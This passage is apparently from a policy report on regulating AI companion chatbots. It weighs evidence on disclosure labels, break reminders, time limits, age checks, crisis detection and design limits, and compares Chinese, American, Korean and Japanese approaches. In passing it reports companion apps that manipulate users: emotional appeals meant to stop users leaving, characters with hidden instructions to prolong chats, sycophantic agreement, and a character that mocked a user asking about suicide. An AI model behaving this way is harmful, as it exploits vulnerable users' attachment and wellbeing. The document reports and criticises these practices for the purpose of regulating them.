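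*China's crackdown on AI companions won't fill the emotional void* (Zhang, 2026) argues that policymakers should also support people who seek comfort from AI. Many of them will probably look for another chatbot if they still need comfort. No published data show how many have done so, or whether fewer people are now emotionally dependent on chatbots.

Growth at the remaining apps would not show that most people who lost a companion had moved there. Maoxiang and Xingye together had about 558,000 daily users in May, ignoring any overlap. Suppose 1% of Doubao's 345 million monthly users had a companion there, and a tenth of those people moved to these two apps and used them daily. The apps would gain 345,000 daily users, an increase of about 60%, even though the other nine in ten had gone elsewhere or stopped.

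To find out, researchers would have to follow the same people across apps. They would need to know how long each person talked to any chatbot, including Doubao's general assistant and foreign services, before and after July. They would also need repeated measures of dependence, loneliness and contact with other people. Xingye users who kept their companions could serve as a comparison group, although the new rules affected them too.

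Researchers can no longer survey users before the closures, but company records could show how much people used their agents. The Economic Observer reported that ByteDance would destroy any chats users had not saved by 15 October. Deleting the chats protects users' privacy, but if ByteDance did not keep anonymous usage statistics, much of the best evidence is gone.

The CAC can learn part of the answer from the usage figures in companies' safety assessments. But time spent is a poor measure of dependence. Someone who chats less because Maoxiang makes free users wait may miss the companion just as much. Switching apps could even increase dependence if a user leaves a free assistant for one that sells a character's secrets for four yuan.

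## Which regulatory measures work

Nobody measured dependence before and after the Chinese closures, and no other government appears to have tested its companion rules either. So the evidence for most measures comes from short experiments with chatbots, trials of age-checking software and older rules for video games. Some of the most widely adopted measures have the least support.

### Reminders that the chatbot is an AI

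Disclosure reminders are meant to make users less attached to a chatbot by keeping them aware that it feels nothing. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who study public health and media, dispute that this works in a February 2026 opinion paper. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, they point out that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't gossip or judge. Confiding tends to increase closeness, so a reminder could even strengthen the attachment.

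The two researchers also think that repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't a person could make someone who feels that only the chatbot supports them feel more alone. They warn that in the most extreme cases this could contribute to suicidal thoughts. They expect the risk to depend on the subject of the conversation, and want research on when companies should send or pause reminders. Michigan State University (2026) adds that the wording needs study.

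The first half of this argument has better support than the second. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) also found people who gave their chats emotional significance while knowing the chats were artificial. It is reasonable to worry that reminders make lonely people feel worse, but no trial has shown this.

Two experiments tested AI labels directly, though on persuasion and advice rather than attachment. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a political position. The chatbot moved their views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a label and by 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. Afterwards, 97.8% of those shown the label recalled it, but it gave them little new information, because at least 98% of those who saw no label also knew they had talked to an AI.

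A third group saw the same label plus the chatbot's instructions, including what it would argue for and that it should hide its aim. The shift fell to 6.3 points. A companion app could similarly disclose, for example, that its characters have instructions to keep users talking. Nobody seems to have tried this. It might not shorten conversations, since the people who saw the chatbot's instructions became more sceptical but wrote slightly more messages than those who saw no label.

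In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues asked 2,610 people to discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot that always took their side. A banner that read "This chatbot is AI, not human" had no detectable effect. Stronger banners warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. These slightly reduced people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again, but didn't reliably change how right they thought they were or how willing they were to make amends. People who saw these warnings felt just as understood and cared for as people who saw none. The estimates are consistent with a small effect on judgement, but a large one is unlikely.

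Labels may matter more when people don't yet know what they are talking to. *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions* (Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues, 2026) reports two randomised studies with 492 people, using an exercise designed to create closeness quickly. In the deeper conversations, the AI's replies created more closeness than human replies, but only when the researchers labelled the AI as human.

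There is therefore a decent case for requiring a clear notice at the start and banning chatbots from claiming to be human, but a weak one for repeating the notice every few hours to someone who has used Replika for a year. But all three experiments were short, so a company or regulator should test repeated reminders by randomly varying their frequency and measuring attachment and distress over several months.

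### Break reminders and time limits

A break reminder probably helps some people who have lost track of time, but there is no good evidence that it reduces dependence on a companion.

Session length, the usual trigger for reminders, may also be the wrong one. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of how young adults perceive their dependence on AI, found that frequency of use and changes in use may be better signs of dependence. Someone who opens an app thirty times a day for ten minutes each time spends five hours on it but never triggers a reminder set for two hours of continuous use. A reminder based on total daily use would reach this person, and so would a notice about rising use if theirs had doubled since last month.

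A time limit is stricter because it locks the user out. The closest large test is China's restriction on video games. From November 2019, companies had to stop anyone under 18 from playing for more than 90 minutes on an ordinary day or three hours on a public holiday, and from playing at all between 10 pm and 8 am. *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, 2023) examined seven billion hours of automatically recorded play in games built with Unity, a common development tool. The share of player profiles with heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day, six days a week, rose from 0.77% before the rule to 0.88% after it. Heavy play also did not fall when China tightened the limits in 2021.

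Heavy play rose by similar or greater amounts in other countries, including Belgium and Russia, so the increase doesn't mean that the rule backfired. Zendle and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the policy was ineffective. Children could borrow an adult's account, hide their location with a VPN or switch to games from small companies that ignored the rule.

However, the data don't show whether children played less, because they don't include players' ages. Tencent, China's largest games company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of the time people spent on its games in September 2020. If minors made up the same share of heavy players in the Unity data and all of them stopped playing heavily, the rate would have fallen only from 0.77% to 0.72%, less than the ordinary variation between weeks. The study is good evidence that heavy gaming as a whole did not fall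 in these games, but weak evidence about minors, the group the law was meant to restrict.

*High compliance and reduced online gaming time among Chinese adolescents* (Zhou, Liao and colleagues, 2025) points the other way. It reports a survey about the 2021 rule of 2,715 young people, averaging just under 11 years old. Their reported play fell from 60 to 44 minutes a day, and 93.6% said they complied. Some may have been embarrassed to admit breaking the rule, and an 11-year-old probably has fewer ways around it than a 16-year-old. Still, a drop of more than a quarter is hard to dismiss entirely.

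A time limit on companion apps may be easier to evade than one on games, because a child who is locked out can ask a general-purpose chatbot to play the same character. The limit therefore has to cover both and count time across them. Less time also does not necessarily mean less dependence. A daily limit that a parent can adjust seems worth trying for young children, but relying on it for older teenagers would be a mistake.

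### Age assurance

Software that estimates age from a selfie avoids asking for a document but gives only a probable answer. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025) reports that the best systems in a trial funded by the Australian government were wrong by an average of 1.3 to 1.5 years. Errors of that size matter because most of the people a regulator cares about are within a few years of the age limit.

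The figures below show how often systems from six providers made the wrong decision when set to admit only people aged 16 or over.

| True age | Wrongly admitted | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Under 13 | 25% | – |
| 13 | 38% | – |
| 14 | 59% | – |
| 15 | 73% | – |
| 16 | – | 14% |
| 17 | – | 9% |
| 21 and over | – | 1% |

These averages exclude two providers whose systems performed consistently badly, so the average for the full group is worse. The published text also gives wrongful refusal rates of 8.5% at age 16 and 2.6% at age 17, which are lower than those in the accompanying table, and does not explain the difference.

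A company can reduce these errors with a buffer. An adults-only service might admit anyone who appears to be 21 or over, refuse anyone who appears to be under 15 and ask everyone in between for another kind of proof. Yoti, a large provider, said in July 2025 that its software estimated 99.3% of 13- to 17-year-olds to be under 21, according to Biometric Update. If so, seven in every thousand would be admitted on their faces alone. But this is the company's own figure, and it doesn't account for teenagers who have someone older pose for the selfie.

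Because of the buffer, many people aged 18 to 20 would have to show a document or use another check, as would older people who look young. In the trial, systems also wrongly admitted users with darker skin more often, and were less accurate for older adults and for women near an age limit.

Age checks also carry privacy risks. Most of the providers delete the image after estimating an age, and two can process it on the user's own device. A document check is more certain but creates a record that could link a user's name to intimate conversations. Biometric Update reported that some providers in the trial were building tools that would let police, regulators or coroners retrace a person's age check. Such a record is harder to justify for visiting a romantic chatbot than for buying alcohol.

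Critics have questioned the trial. Electronic Frontiers Australia, a digital rights group whose representative resigned from the trial's advisory board, says there are "significant gaps and margins of error". The Free Speech Union of Australia, which opposes such checks, objects that the trial team appointed the only peer reviewer. Both groups have a political position, but the trial's own error rates support the complaint about accuracy.

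Ambrose proposes an alternative, a "child flag" that a parent switches on when setting up a phone or computer. Apps would receive the flag without checking anyone's identity. This protects privacy well, but it works only if parents set the flag, and a teenager with a second-hand phone could avoid it. A sensible compromise would be for apps to treat any flagged user as a child and require stronger checks only for the riskiest features, such as sexual role-play.

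### Crisis detection

Even an apparently accurate crisis detector produces many false alarms when few users are in danger.

In a hypothetical example, a service has 1,000,000 users, and 1,500 of them (0.15%) are at risk. Its detector has 95% sensitivity, meaning it flags 95% of those at risk, and 99% specificity, meaning it leaves 99% of the others unflagged.

| | At risk | Not at risk |
|---|---|---|
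| Flagged | 1,425 | 9,985 |
| Not flagged | 75 | 988,515 |

The detector finds nearly everyone in danger. But it raises 11,410 alerts, of which only 1,425 are right, or about one in eight.

Whether this many false alarms is acceptable depends on what the company does after an alert. If it shows a helpline number, the 9,985 people flagged by mistake lose a few seconds and perhaps feel misunderstood. If it has to contact a guardian after every alert, seven out of eight messages will concern someone who isn't at risk. A parent may read that a daughter is suicidal when she was writing a sad story. A gay teenager could lose control over what a hostile parent learns. Others may hear about such cases and stop mentioning suicide to the chatbot, which would make it harder to find the 1,425 people who were flagged correctly.

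The problem grows if the software checks repeatedly. If each weekly check had an independent 1% chance of error, about 41% of users who were never at risk would trigger at least one false alarm in a year. In practice, the same users would probably trigger many of the false alarms, so fewer people would be affected, but someone who writes horror fiction or makes dark jokes might trigger one every month.

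Improving specificity helps more than improving sensitivity. At 99.9% specificity, false alarms would fall to about 1,000 and nearly three in five alerts would be correct. The same detector would reach nearly three in five at only 99% specificity on a higher-risk app, where 1.5% of users were in danger instead of 0.15%. A regulator can't judge a detector by its advertised accuracy alone, and should ask what share of its alerts were correct on the service in question.

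Companies can match the response to the strength of the evidence. A weak signal could prompt a gentle question and a helpline number. A trained person could read the relevant messages before the company contacts anyone else. At ten minutes each, reviewing all 11,410 alerts would take about 1,900 hours, so small companies would need to share a review service or send only the most serious alerts for review. A stranger would be reading a private conversation, though that seems less intrusive than mistakenly contacting a parent.

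Users could also name a trusted person for emergencies in advance, as suggested in *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations*, a review of earlier research. A 17-year-old who fears her father could name an aunt. A law that requires the company to contact a guardian should at least let it choose another adult or an emergency service when contacting the guardian would be dangerous.

Users can also refuse a referral. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) examines what happens next, which many protocols barely address. Helpline referrals are inexpensive and reasonable to require, but it is unclear how many people follow them or how many lives they save.

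### Limits on design

A ban on obstructing users who try to leave a chat has the best evidence of any measure here, because the farewell experiments tested the behaviour it would prohibit. Its main weakness is that a company could make its emotional appeal at another time, by sending a notification ten minutes after the user leaves or hinting at a secret halfway through a chat, as Xingye does. A good rule would cover any emotional appeal meant to delay or reverse a decision to leave, including one sent as a notification.

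The British trial by Kirk and colleagues provides reasonable support for rules against simulated feelings. A warmer style increased participants' sadness at parting, their feeling of being understood, their reliance on the chatbot and their willingness to share personal information. But the researchers changed several aspects of warmth at once, so the trial doesn't show what banning "I missed you" alone would achieve.

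Attachment in the trial peaked at moderate warmth, so a law that prohibited only excessive warmth could backfire. A company with an extremely effusive character might tone it down to the level at which people become most attached. Legislators would need either a fairly low limit or a direct test of attachment, which is much harder to write into law. Kirk and colleagues add that growing attachment isn't always a bad sign, since healthy human relationships also deepen after the novelty fades.

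The evidence for limiting memory is weaker. Shi and colleagues want a cap on what a chatbot remembers from one emotional conversation to the next, because they think familiarity speeds up attachment. That is plausible, and *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* also treats memory of past interactions as necessary for an ongoing relationship. But memory changed few outcomes in the British trial. The trial's four weeks may have been too short for shared history to matter much, or attachment may depend mostly on a warm tone.

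Privacy is a better reason to limit memory. A companion has to store secrets to remember them, and people worry less about privacy when a chatbot seems more human. A company could let users see and delete what it has stored, but keep information needed for safety, such as a child's peanut allergy. That would protect users if the company's data leaked or were sold in a bankruptcy.

Shi and colleagues also propose that companies stop using metrics such as time spent and return visits to shape emotional conversations. This targets the incentive behind several harmful features at once. But outsiders can't see which metrics a company uses to train its model, so the rule would have little effect without inspections of internal records.

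Any of these limits can hurt existing users if a company applies it abruptly. *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes someone who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with one companion in just over a year. When an update made it colder, the user felt rejected, grieved and left altogether, despite knowing it wasn't human. Namvarpour and colleagues found similar distress in posts relevant to teenagers, including panic during service outages. Companies should give notice, let people save their conversations and change the character gradually, unless a feature is dangerous enough to remove at once.

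### Rules that depend on the companion's role

Some laws treat a virtual girlfriend more strictly than a virtual friend or coach. This makes sense for sexual content, where the companion's role is closely connected to the harm. It makes less sense for dependence, since Agarwal and colleagues found more disruption to daily life with coaches and guardians than with romantic partners.

That comparison might be misleading, because people whose lives are already in disorder have more reason to seek a coach. Either way, role is a poor dividing line, because support of some kind appeared in 73% of the interactions and in every role, so a user can get much the same comfort from a coach as from a soulmate. Roles also change during use, as when Chinese users turned language tutors into romantic partners. A company could also relabel a boyfriend as a "life coach" without changing the software.

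A rule based on behaviour would be harder to evade. It could prohibit any character from pleading with users, discouraging their other relationships or claiming to need them.

### Audits and liability

Audits protect users only indirectly, by showing whether other measures work. Most current tests are too short to show this well. They typically send a chatbot one alarming message and grade the reply, while a user may talk to the same character for months. *When Chatbots Accommodate* compared longer conversations and found that GPT-4.1 tended to give distressed users advice, while Replika kept asking questions and offering warmth.

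Longer audits are harder to review because nobody can read millions of conversations. The researchers used another AI model to classify about 47,000 messages, and it missed about two-thirds of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere. An auditor who relied on such software without checking its results by hand could wrongly conclude that a product rarely challenges its users.

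Shi and colleagues want large companies to publish independent audits of whether heavy emotional use is associated with loneliness and less human contact. These figures would be useful, but they wouldn't show that companions cause loneliness, because lonely people already use companions more. An auditor could learn much more by having the company turn off a feature for a random group of consenting users and comparing them with the rest. The regulator should choose the auditor, even if the company pays.

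Liability gives companies a reason to fix dangers that no legislator foresaw, as Character.AI's response to the families' lawsuits suggests. But lawsuits are slow, and a bankrupt company can't pay much.

Liability can also distort a crisis protocol. Each of the 75 cases the detector missed in the example could lead to a ruinous lawsuit, while few of the 9,985 people wrongly flagged would sue. A company worried mainly about damages would make its detector more sensitive and accept thousands more false alarms. A law could correct this by protecting companies that follow a tested protocol and by penalising careless disclosure to guardians.

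The evidence for all these measures compares as follows:

| Measure | Strength of evidence | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI notice at first contact | Moderate | Little effect on people who already know |
| Repeated disclosure reminders | Weak; short tests of AI labels found no effect | Distress for isolated users |
| Break reminders | Very weak | Missing frequent short sessions |
| Time limits for minors | Mixed, from video games | Borrowed accounts and substitute apps |
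| Age assurance | Good on accuracy, little on wellbeing | Errors near the limit; loss of privacy |
| Helpline referral | Plausible, effect unmeasured | Users ignore it |
| Contacting a guardian | Weak | False alarms and unsafe homes |
| Ban on obstructing exit | Strong for time spent | Appeals move to other parts of the app |
| Limits on simulated feelings | Moderate, mainly one large trial | Half-measures; grief after sudden changes |
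| Memory limits | Weak for attachment, better for privacy | Loss of safety information |
| Rules based on role | Weak for dependence | Relabelling and changing roles |
| Independent audits | Indirect | Short or unreliable tests |
| Liability | Suggestive, from individual cases | Slow, and weak against insolvent companies |

### Whether to restrict adults

Adults may choose a companion for reasons that others find odd, and a government usually needs strong evidence of harm before it stops them. The benefits are real for some people, and someone who is housebound or recently widowed may have no person to talk to late at night. In the experiments reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, people underestimated how much a companion would relieve their loneliness, so the product's appeal did not depend simply on inflated expectations.

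The average adult doesn't seem to suffer much either. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant overall effect on social health, loneliness or relationships. The 183 participants chatted with a companion or played word games every day for 21 days. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* reports that the word games were more habit-forming than the companion four weeks after the trial. The trial was too small to detect rare harms, and its participants hadn't sought out a companion themselves. But people who want to ban companions because they are addictive would need a reason to keep word games legal.

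However, *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot could leave people lonelier even if they enjoyed the conversation. Some participants in the British trial came to like their companion less but found parting from it harder. If the same happens to long-term users, their continued use is poor evidence that they are glad of it.

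Manipulation weakens the argument from autonomy further. When an adult decides to keep talking after a character has pretended to be frightened, the adult has made a choice, but the company has interfered with it. This is a reason to ban such manipulation rather than take the companion away, because the ban gives the adult more control over the conversation.

A general ban would also have drawbacks that its supporters tend to ignore. Adults who rely on an AI companion would lose it, and some would move to foreign or unregulated apps. Age checks already require adults to give up some privacy to protect children, and a test for emotional vulnerability would require them to give up far more.

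On present evidence, governments should leave adults free to use companions but prohibit companions from obstructing users who try to leave, falsely claiming to be human, or following hidden instructions to prolong use. They could also require companions to offer a lock that users set themselves, such as no chatting after midnight, and forbid the character from talking users out of it. This would help people who want to cut down, while leaving everyone else free to choose.

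The hardest case is an adult who wants a jealous character that begs them to stay. Some people enjoy that in fiction, and a flat ban on pleading would take it from them. A law could allow it if the user has deliberately switched it on, can switch it off at any time and has an exit button that ends the chat at once. Trials with long-term users would justify a stricter rule if they showed that such characters did lasting harm even under those conditions.

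## How regulators learn from deployments in other countries

A government that delays restricting companion AI can watch what happens in countries that act first, but its own citizens go on using the apps in the meantime. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described this timing problem in a 1980 book. Early on, a society can still control a technology but doesn't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are plain to see, reining the technology in takes far more time and money, according to the passage from Collingridge that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Bengio and colleagues describe much the same problem for general-purpose AI as the "evidence dilemma".

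Companion chatbots fit the first half of Collingridge's dilemma well, which is that a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that regulators have often escaped the dilemma when a new technology caused a familiar kind of damage, such as air pollution. They have had more trouble with risks that depend on how people respond to a technology. Emotional dependence is one such risk.

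The idea that a technology is hard to control once it is widely used fits companion AI less well. Cars and power stations take decades to replace, whereas ByteDance removed Doubao's custom characters in one evening. Late control of a companion can be fast, but it hurts users who have become attached, and there are more of them every month. Restricting a feature before people build relationships around it is therefore kinder.

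Collingridge recommended keeping options open and making decisions that are easy to correct. Genus and Stirling add that experience with similar technologies can help a government avoid big mistakes, even if it knows little about the new one. But that experience only helps if governments have learned from it. Ambrose complains that legislators are reusing age verification and bans from social media policy, even though these measures were flawed there too.

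### What a year of waiting is worth

Suppose a rule on companions costs society 40 units a year and removes all the harm they do. There is a 30% chance that this harm is 100 units a year and a 70% chance that it is zero. The government is planning for five years.

Adopting the rule now costs 40 a year for five years, or 200 in total. Never adopting it leads to an expected harm of 150, because there is a 30% chance of the bad case, in which the harm is 500. If the government waits a year, the expected harm in that year is 30. If it then learns the truth from another country, it adopts the rule only in the bad case, at an expected cost of 0.3 × 4 × 40 = 48. The expected total for waiting is therefore 78, much lower than for either alternative.

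Now suppose that in the bad case, harm is 600 units in the first year, perhaps because a popular app launches without safeguards, and 100 units in each later year, as before.

| Choice | Harm of 100 every year | Harm of 600 in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 200 | 200 |
| Never act | 150 | 300 |
| Wait a year, learn the truth, then decide | 78 | 228 |

Acting now becomes the best choice, because the government would learn the truth only after most of the damage.

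Waiting also loses its advantage if the government learns nothing during the year. In the original example, the government would then face the same odds as before. Adopting the rule after a year would cost 30 + 160 = 190. Never adopting it would cost 150, but the government could have chosen that option at the start.

Whether to wait also depends on how much loss the rule itself causes. If it caused a loss of 5 units a year instead of 40, the total loss would be 25 from acting now and 36 from waiting. With the other numbers unchanged, any rule that causes a loss of less than about 8 units a year is worth adopting immediately. A ban on obstructing users who want to leave is probably below that threshold, since it takes away nothing that most users want. A ban on companions for all adults would cause a much larger loss, so a government has more to gain by learning first.

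### Learning, imitation, competition and pressure

Two countries can pass similar laws without either learning from the other. Political scientists use the term policy diffusion when earlier decisions elsewhere systematically influence a government's own decisions. *Four Ways We Can Improve Policy Diffusion Research* (Gilardi, 2016) adapts this definition from earlier work. Diffusion can happen for several reasons, and only some of them make the later law better.

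Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, used antismoking laws in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 to separate four reasons that policies spread. Some cities learn from what a policy did elsewhere, while others imitate a city they want to resemble. Shipan and Volden compare learning to a child avoiding a hot stove after seeing someone get burned, and imitation to a child jumping off a garage roof because an older brother did. Cities also respond to competition for business, and state governments can coerce them.

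Shipan and Volden tested for learning by checking whether a city was more likely to adopt a law once many others in its state had it. They tested for imitation by looking at whether the city's nearest larger neighbour had adopted the law. They found evidence of all four mechanisms. The effect of imitation faded soonest, and large cities were better at learning and less prone to imitate.

One test for learning treats widespread adoption of a policy as a sign of its success. That is reasonable for smoking bans, because other studies had shown that the bans worked and few cities repealed them. The test would work badly for companion laws, because nobody has shown that most of these rules work. Researchers can hardly use geographic closeness to distinguish learning from imitation either. Gilardi reports a review of more than 100 diffusion studies in which researchers had used it as a measure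 of learning ten times and of imitation eleven times.

For companion laws, better evidence would look like this:

- **Learning:** officials cite results from abroad, copy the parts that worked and drop the parts that failed.
- **Imitation:** a government follows one it admires before any results exist. Gilardi adds that the burden of proof shifts as a policy becomes normal, until its opponents have to explain why their country should be different.
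- **Competition:** a government loosens or tightens its rules after a rival for the same companies does so, and officials talk about investment.
- **Pressure:** a powerful state or international lender threatens sanctions or offers aid, as some theories in *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2007) suggest, or a higher level of government overrides local law.

Shared wording is useful evidence of contact, but it doesn't show who influenced whom or whether an official copied a passage because it had worked. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (2026) counts identical strings of five, eight and ten words in guidance for schools, and gives an example of copying that involves West Virginia, Utah and a template from the organisation TeachAI. Rules can also resemble each other without any contact. *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector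 AI Registers* (2026) warns that similar policies may reflect similar problems or a limited vocabulary for describing AI.

American legislators chose a reminder every three hours before anyone had measured whether it reduces dependence, so they can't have learned that it does. They may have learned that such a rule can pass and that companies can comply with it, which Gilardi also counts as learning.

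Chinese officials cited American lawsuits mainly as proof that AI companions could be dangerous. Regulators can learn from another country's deployments in this way without judging whether its laws work. This is also easier than learning from its laws, because harm often becomes visible before anyone can evaluate a rule.

### Why foreign evidence may not transfer

South Korea's two leading character-chat apps, Zeta and Crack, have far younger users than Character.AI, the best-known American app. *'AI 친구' 찾는 10대 수십만명…청소년 보호 입법 첫발* (이, 2026) reports that teenagers made up 58.3% of Zeta's monthly users and 47.8% of Crack's in August 2026. About a tenth of Character.AI's American accounts were listed with an age under 18. Some children on Character.AI lied about their age, and the Korean figures include 18- and 19-year-olds, but the gap is still large.

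Zeta's users also seem to spend much longer in the app than users of China's Maoxiang, who average under 15 minutes a day. Lee Ju-hee, a member of the Korean parliament, said that people had used Zeta for 110 million hours in one month. About 1.58 million people used it in August, so if the two figures describe similar months, users averaged a little over two hours a day. A study that found no harm among Maoxiang's users would therefore be weak evidence about Zeta's.

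Language can change how well a safeguard works. A crisis detector that performs well in English may miss Korean slang or mistake a common exaggeration for a threat. *AI 캐릭터챗, 보호모드 켜도 '자살 조롱'* (안 and 서, 2026) describes a test that Kim Sun-min, another Korean legislator, had staff run on character-chat apps with "safe mode" on. When the tester asked "Should I die?", a character accused the user of trying the same old trick, and the story continued to a death and a memorial. One test can't show how often this happens, but an American company's good results in English wouldn't have ruled it out.

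The benefit of referring users to a helpline also depends on a country's health services. A referral helps more where someone answers at night and can arrange treatment that week than where the caller joins a waiting list. The results of even a perfect American trial of referrals would therefore depend partly on American health care.

News of a rare tragedy spreads further than news of ordinary use, so a regulator in Seoul or Beijing hears about a death in Florida but not about the millions of users to whom nothing happened. Harm in the United States is also unusually visible because families can sue and publish their complaints. Kim Ha-na, a Korean lawyer, said at a policy forum in November that a bereaved family in South Korea would struggle to prove that a company was negligent or that its chatbot caused the death. The small number of Korean lawsuits is therefore weak evidence that Korean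 apps are safer.

In the earlier example, the cost of waiting rises from 78 to about 115 if the foreign evidence gives the right answer for the home country only 80% of the time. If it is right less than about 61% of the time, the government would do better to ignore it. A regulator can get more reliable evidence by repeating the foreign test at home instead of relying on its result. Korean officials could, for instance, run the farewell test on Zeta and Crack within weeks.

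### Governments without a dedicated law

Few jurisdictions have adopted measures specific to chatbots, according to UNICEF's *When AI becomes a friend*. South Korea has no law dedicated to companion AI yet, but its officials and legislators are moving quickly towards one. In June 2026 the legislator Jo In-cheol introduced two bills that Herald Business' *'Our Children's AI Safety Package Act' introduced in National Assembly* describes as a safety net for children who use AI. They would require age checks, a guardian's consent, time limits and a response to dangerous situations such as self-harm. A parliamentary committee put them on its agenda on 8 September.

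In July the South Korean parliament's research service called for new regulation. It said children were more likely than adults to become addicted to chatbots, beginning with emotional dependence, as Financial News' *Good job, I'm on your side"... AI that hooks children on emotions* (2026) reports. It also pointed out that many countries had adopted tougher measures while South Korea still relied on conventional rules, according to MLex's *South Korea urged to strengthen oversight of children's AI chatbots* (2026).

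At a parliamentary audit on 12 October, Lee cited American rules and demanded fast legislation. Kim Jong-cheol, who chairs the media regulator, agreed in principle and promised to work on amendments with other ministries (안 and 서, 2026, *이주희 "청소년 AI 챗봇 제타, 보호장치 시급"*). The same day, Kim Sun-min said that officials were still reviewing 76 of 119 complaints about character-chat apps, some of them more than a year old. On 21 October, the country's content review body announced that it would start formal reviews of AI chat services in November (박, 2026, *AI 채팅서 성적 대화·선정적 캐릭터 확산...11월 심의*).

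The most detailed plan appeared on 30 November, when the head of a research group working for the regulator outlined a law to protect users of AI services. The law would have a separate category for "relational" AI. Companies that offer it would have to respond to crises, switch on protections for teenagers by default and avoid designs that cause emotional dependence. AI services of any kind could not obstruct users who want to stop using them. The law would set these duties and leave the technical details to industry codes approved by the government, according to inews24's *AI 이용자보호법 윤곽* (2026).

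None of these Korean officials and legislators said the country should wait for foreign results. A lawyer for Wrtn, the company behind Crack, came closest by suggesting that voluntary rules be tried first to see which ones needed a law. A prosecutor at the same forum said even next year would be too late.

Foreign laws nevertheless feature in the Korean debate, mostly as a reason to act quickly. ZDNet Korea's *친구처럼 다가온 'AI 캐릭터챗'* (2026) contrasted South Korea with Australia three days after the Australian government published its draft duty of care, before anyone could know whether it worked. This looks like Gilardi's shift in the burden of proof. But Korean legislators also have domestic evidence. The charity Green Umbrella surveyed 3,300 young people in March, and about a third had confided in a chatbot when they were struggling.

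That survey also gives reason to doubt time limits, a popular measure. Only 6.2% of the young people chose them as the protection they most needed, while 39.7% wanted limits on entering personal information and 28.9% wanted dangerous questions and answers blocked. ZDNet Korea reported in October that Crack and Zeta had nonetheless both chosen a daily limit of three hours and a monthly spending limit of 100,000 won (roughly US$73) for teenagers. Teenagers may underrate a limit they would dislike, but practice in other countries can't show whether they do.

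Japan's recent measures concern children's internet use in general. A Cabinet Office study published in May 2026 found that more than half of teenage girls had asked AI for advice on personal problems (Ryall, 2026, *Japan confronts the dark side of its teenagers' AI addiction*). In November the Children and Families Agency issued its first national guidelines for parents. They recommend that parents move from supervising to advising at ages 13 to 15, and generally let 16- to 18-year-olds decide for themselves (News On Japan, *Japan Unveils Guidelines for Children's Internet Use*). The government is also considering tighter rules for social media. If the guidelines' approach extended to companion AI, 16-year-olds in Japan could generally decide for themselves whether to use it, a choice the GUARD Act would take away from 16-year-olds in the United States.

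### Ways to produce better evidence

Other countries can use only what a regulator publishes. They can read the answers that eSafety collected, but so far they can't read those that the FTC collected or the safety assessments that Chinese companies submit.

| Instrument | What it can reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Information order | What companies do and know now | They can report only what they measured |
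| Annual report | Changes over time | A count can rise because detection improved |
| Safety assessment | Risks before launch or a major change | The company writes it, often in confidence |
| Researcher access | Patterns no official thought to ask about | Privacy risks; mostly correlations |
| Trial | Whether a feature or rule changes outcomes | Needs companies' cooperation; misses rare harms |
| Review clause | Nothing by itself | Legislators may renew a law without evidence |

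These instruments work best together. If annual reports show that crisis referrals doubled, researchers with access to anonymised records could check whether more users were in distress. Australia's draft duty of care would help by requiring companies to record the risks they find and what they do about them. A legislature can also ask advisers to collect what is already known. Virginia's technology commission, JCOTS, did this in *AI Chatbots* (2026), a supplement on companionship and minors to its report from the previous year.

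Only a trial can reliably show whether a measure reduces dependence. A regulator could have a company introduce break reminders for a random half of its users in January and for the rest in July. An effect of 0.10 standard deviations would be about the size of the change in loneliness when people gave up AI for two weeks. Detecting it would take about 1,600 people in each group by the usual statistical standards, and Zeta has enough users for hundreds of such trials.

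Suicides are rare, so a trial would need about 470,000 people in each group to detect a fall from 10 to 5 per 100,000 people in a year. Few countries could run a trial that large alone, which is a good reason for regulators to agree on common definitions and pool their figures.

A review clause makes a law expire, or forces legislators to reconsider it, on a set date. In the earlier example, a government that adopts the rule now and repeals it after a year if companions prove harmless would have a loss of 40 + 48 = 88, only slightly more than the 78 for waiting. Its loss would still be 88 even if companions would have done 600 units of harm in the first year without the rule. But the government can't observe harm that its rule prevents, so it would need evidence from a trial or from a country that has waited to adopt the rule.

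### What other countries can learn from China

In February 2026, before China's rules took effect, Singer and Sheehan described the Chinese and American rules as "parallel, large-scale experiments" and urged policymakers in both countries to study the results. They suggested that liability may suit continuing harms to individuals, while detailed technical rules may suit larger threats, but acknowledged that neither approach had been tested at scale.

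Western legislators have shown little sign so far of borrowing from China. Senator Hawley proposed banning companions for minors two months before China published its draft Interim Measures, so that idea did not come from them. New York's second law came after China's final text, but there seems to be no public evidence linking the two. Western politicians may also be reluctant to acknowledge borrowing from China, because governments imitate those they want to resemble and few American senators would gain votes by praising the Cyberspace Administration of China.

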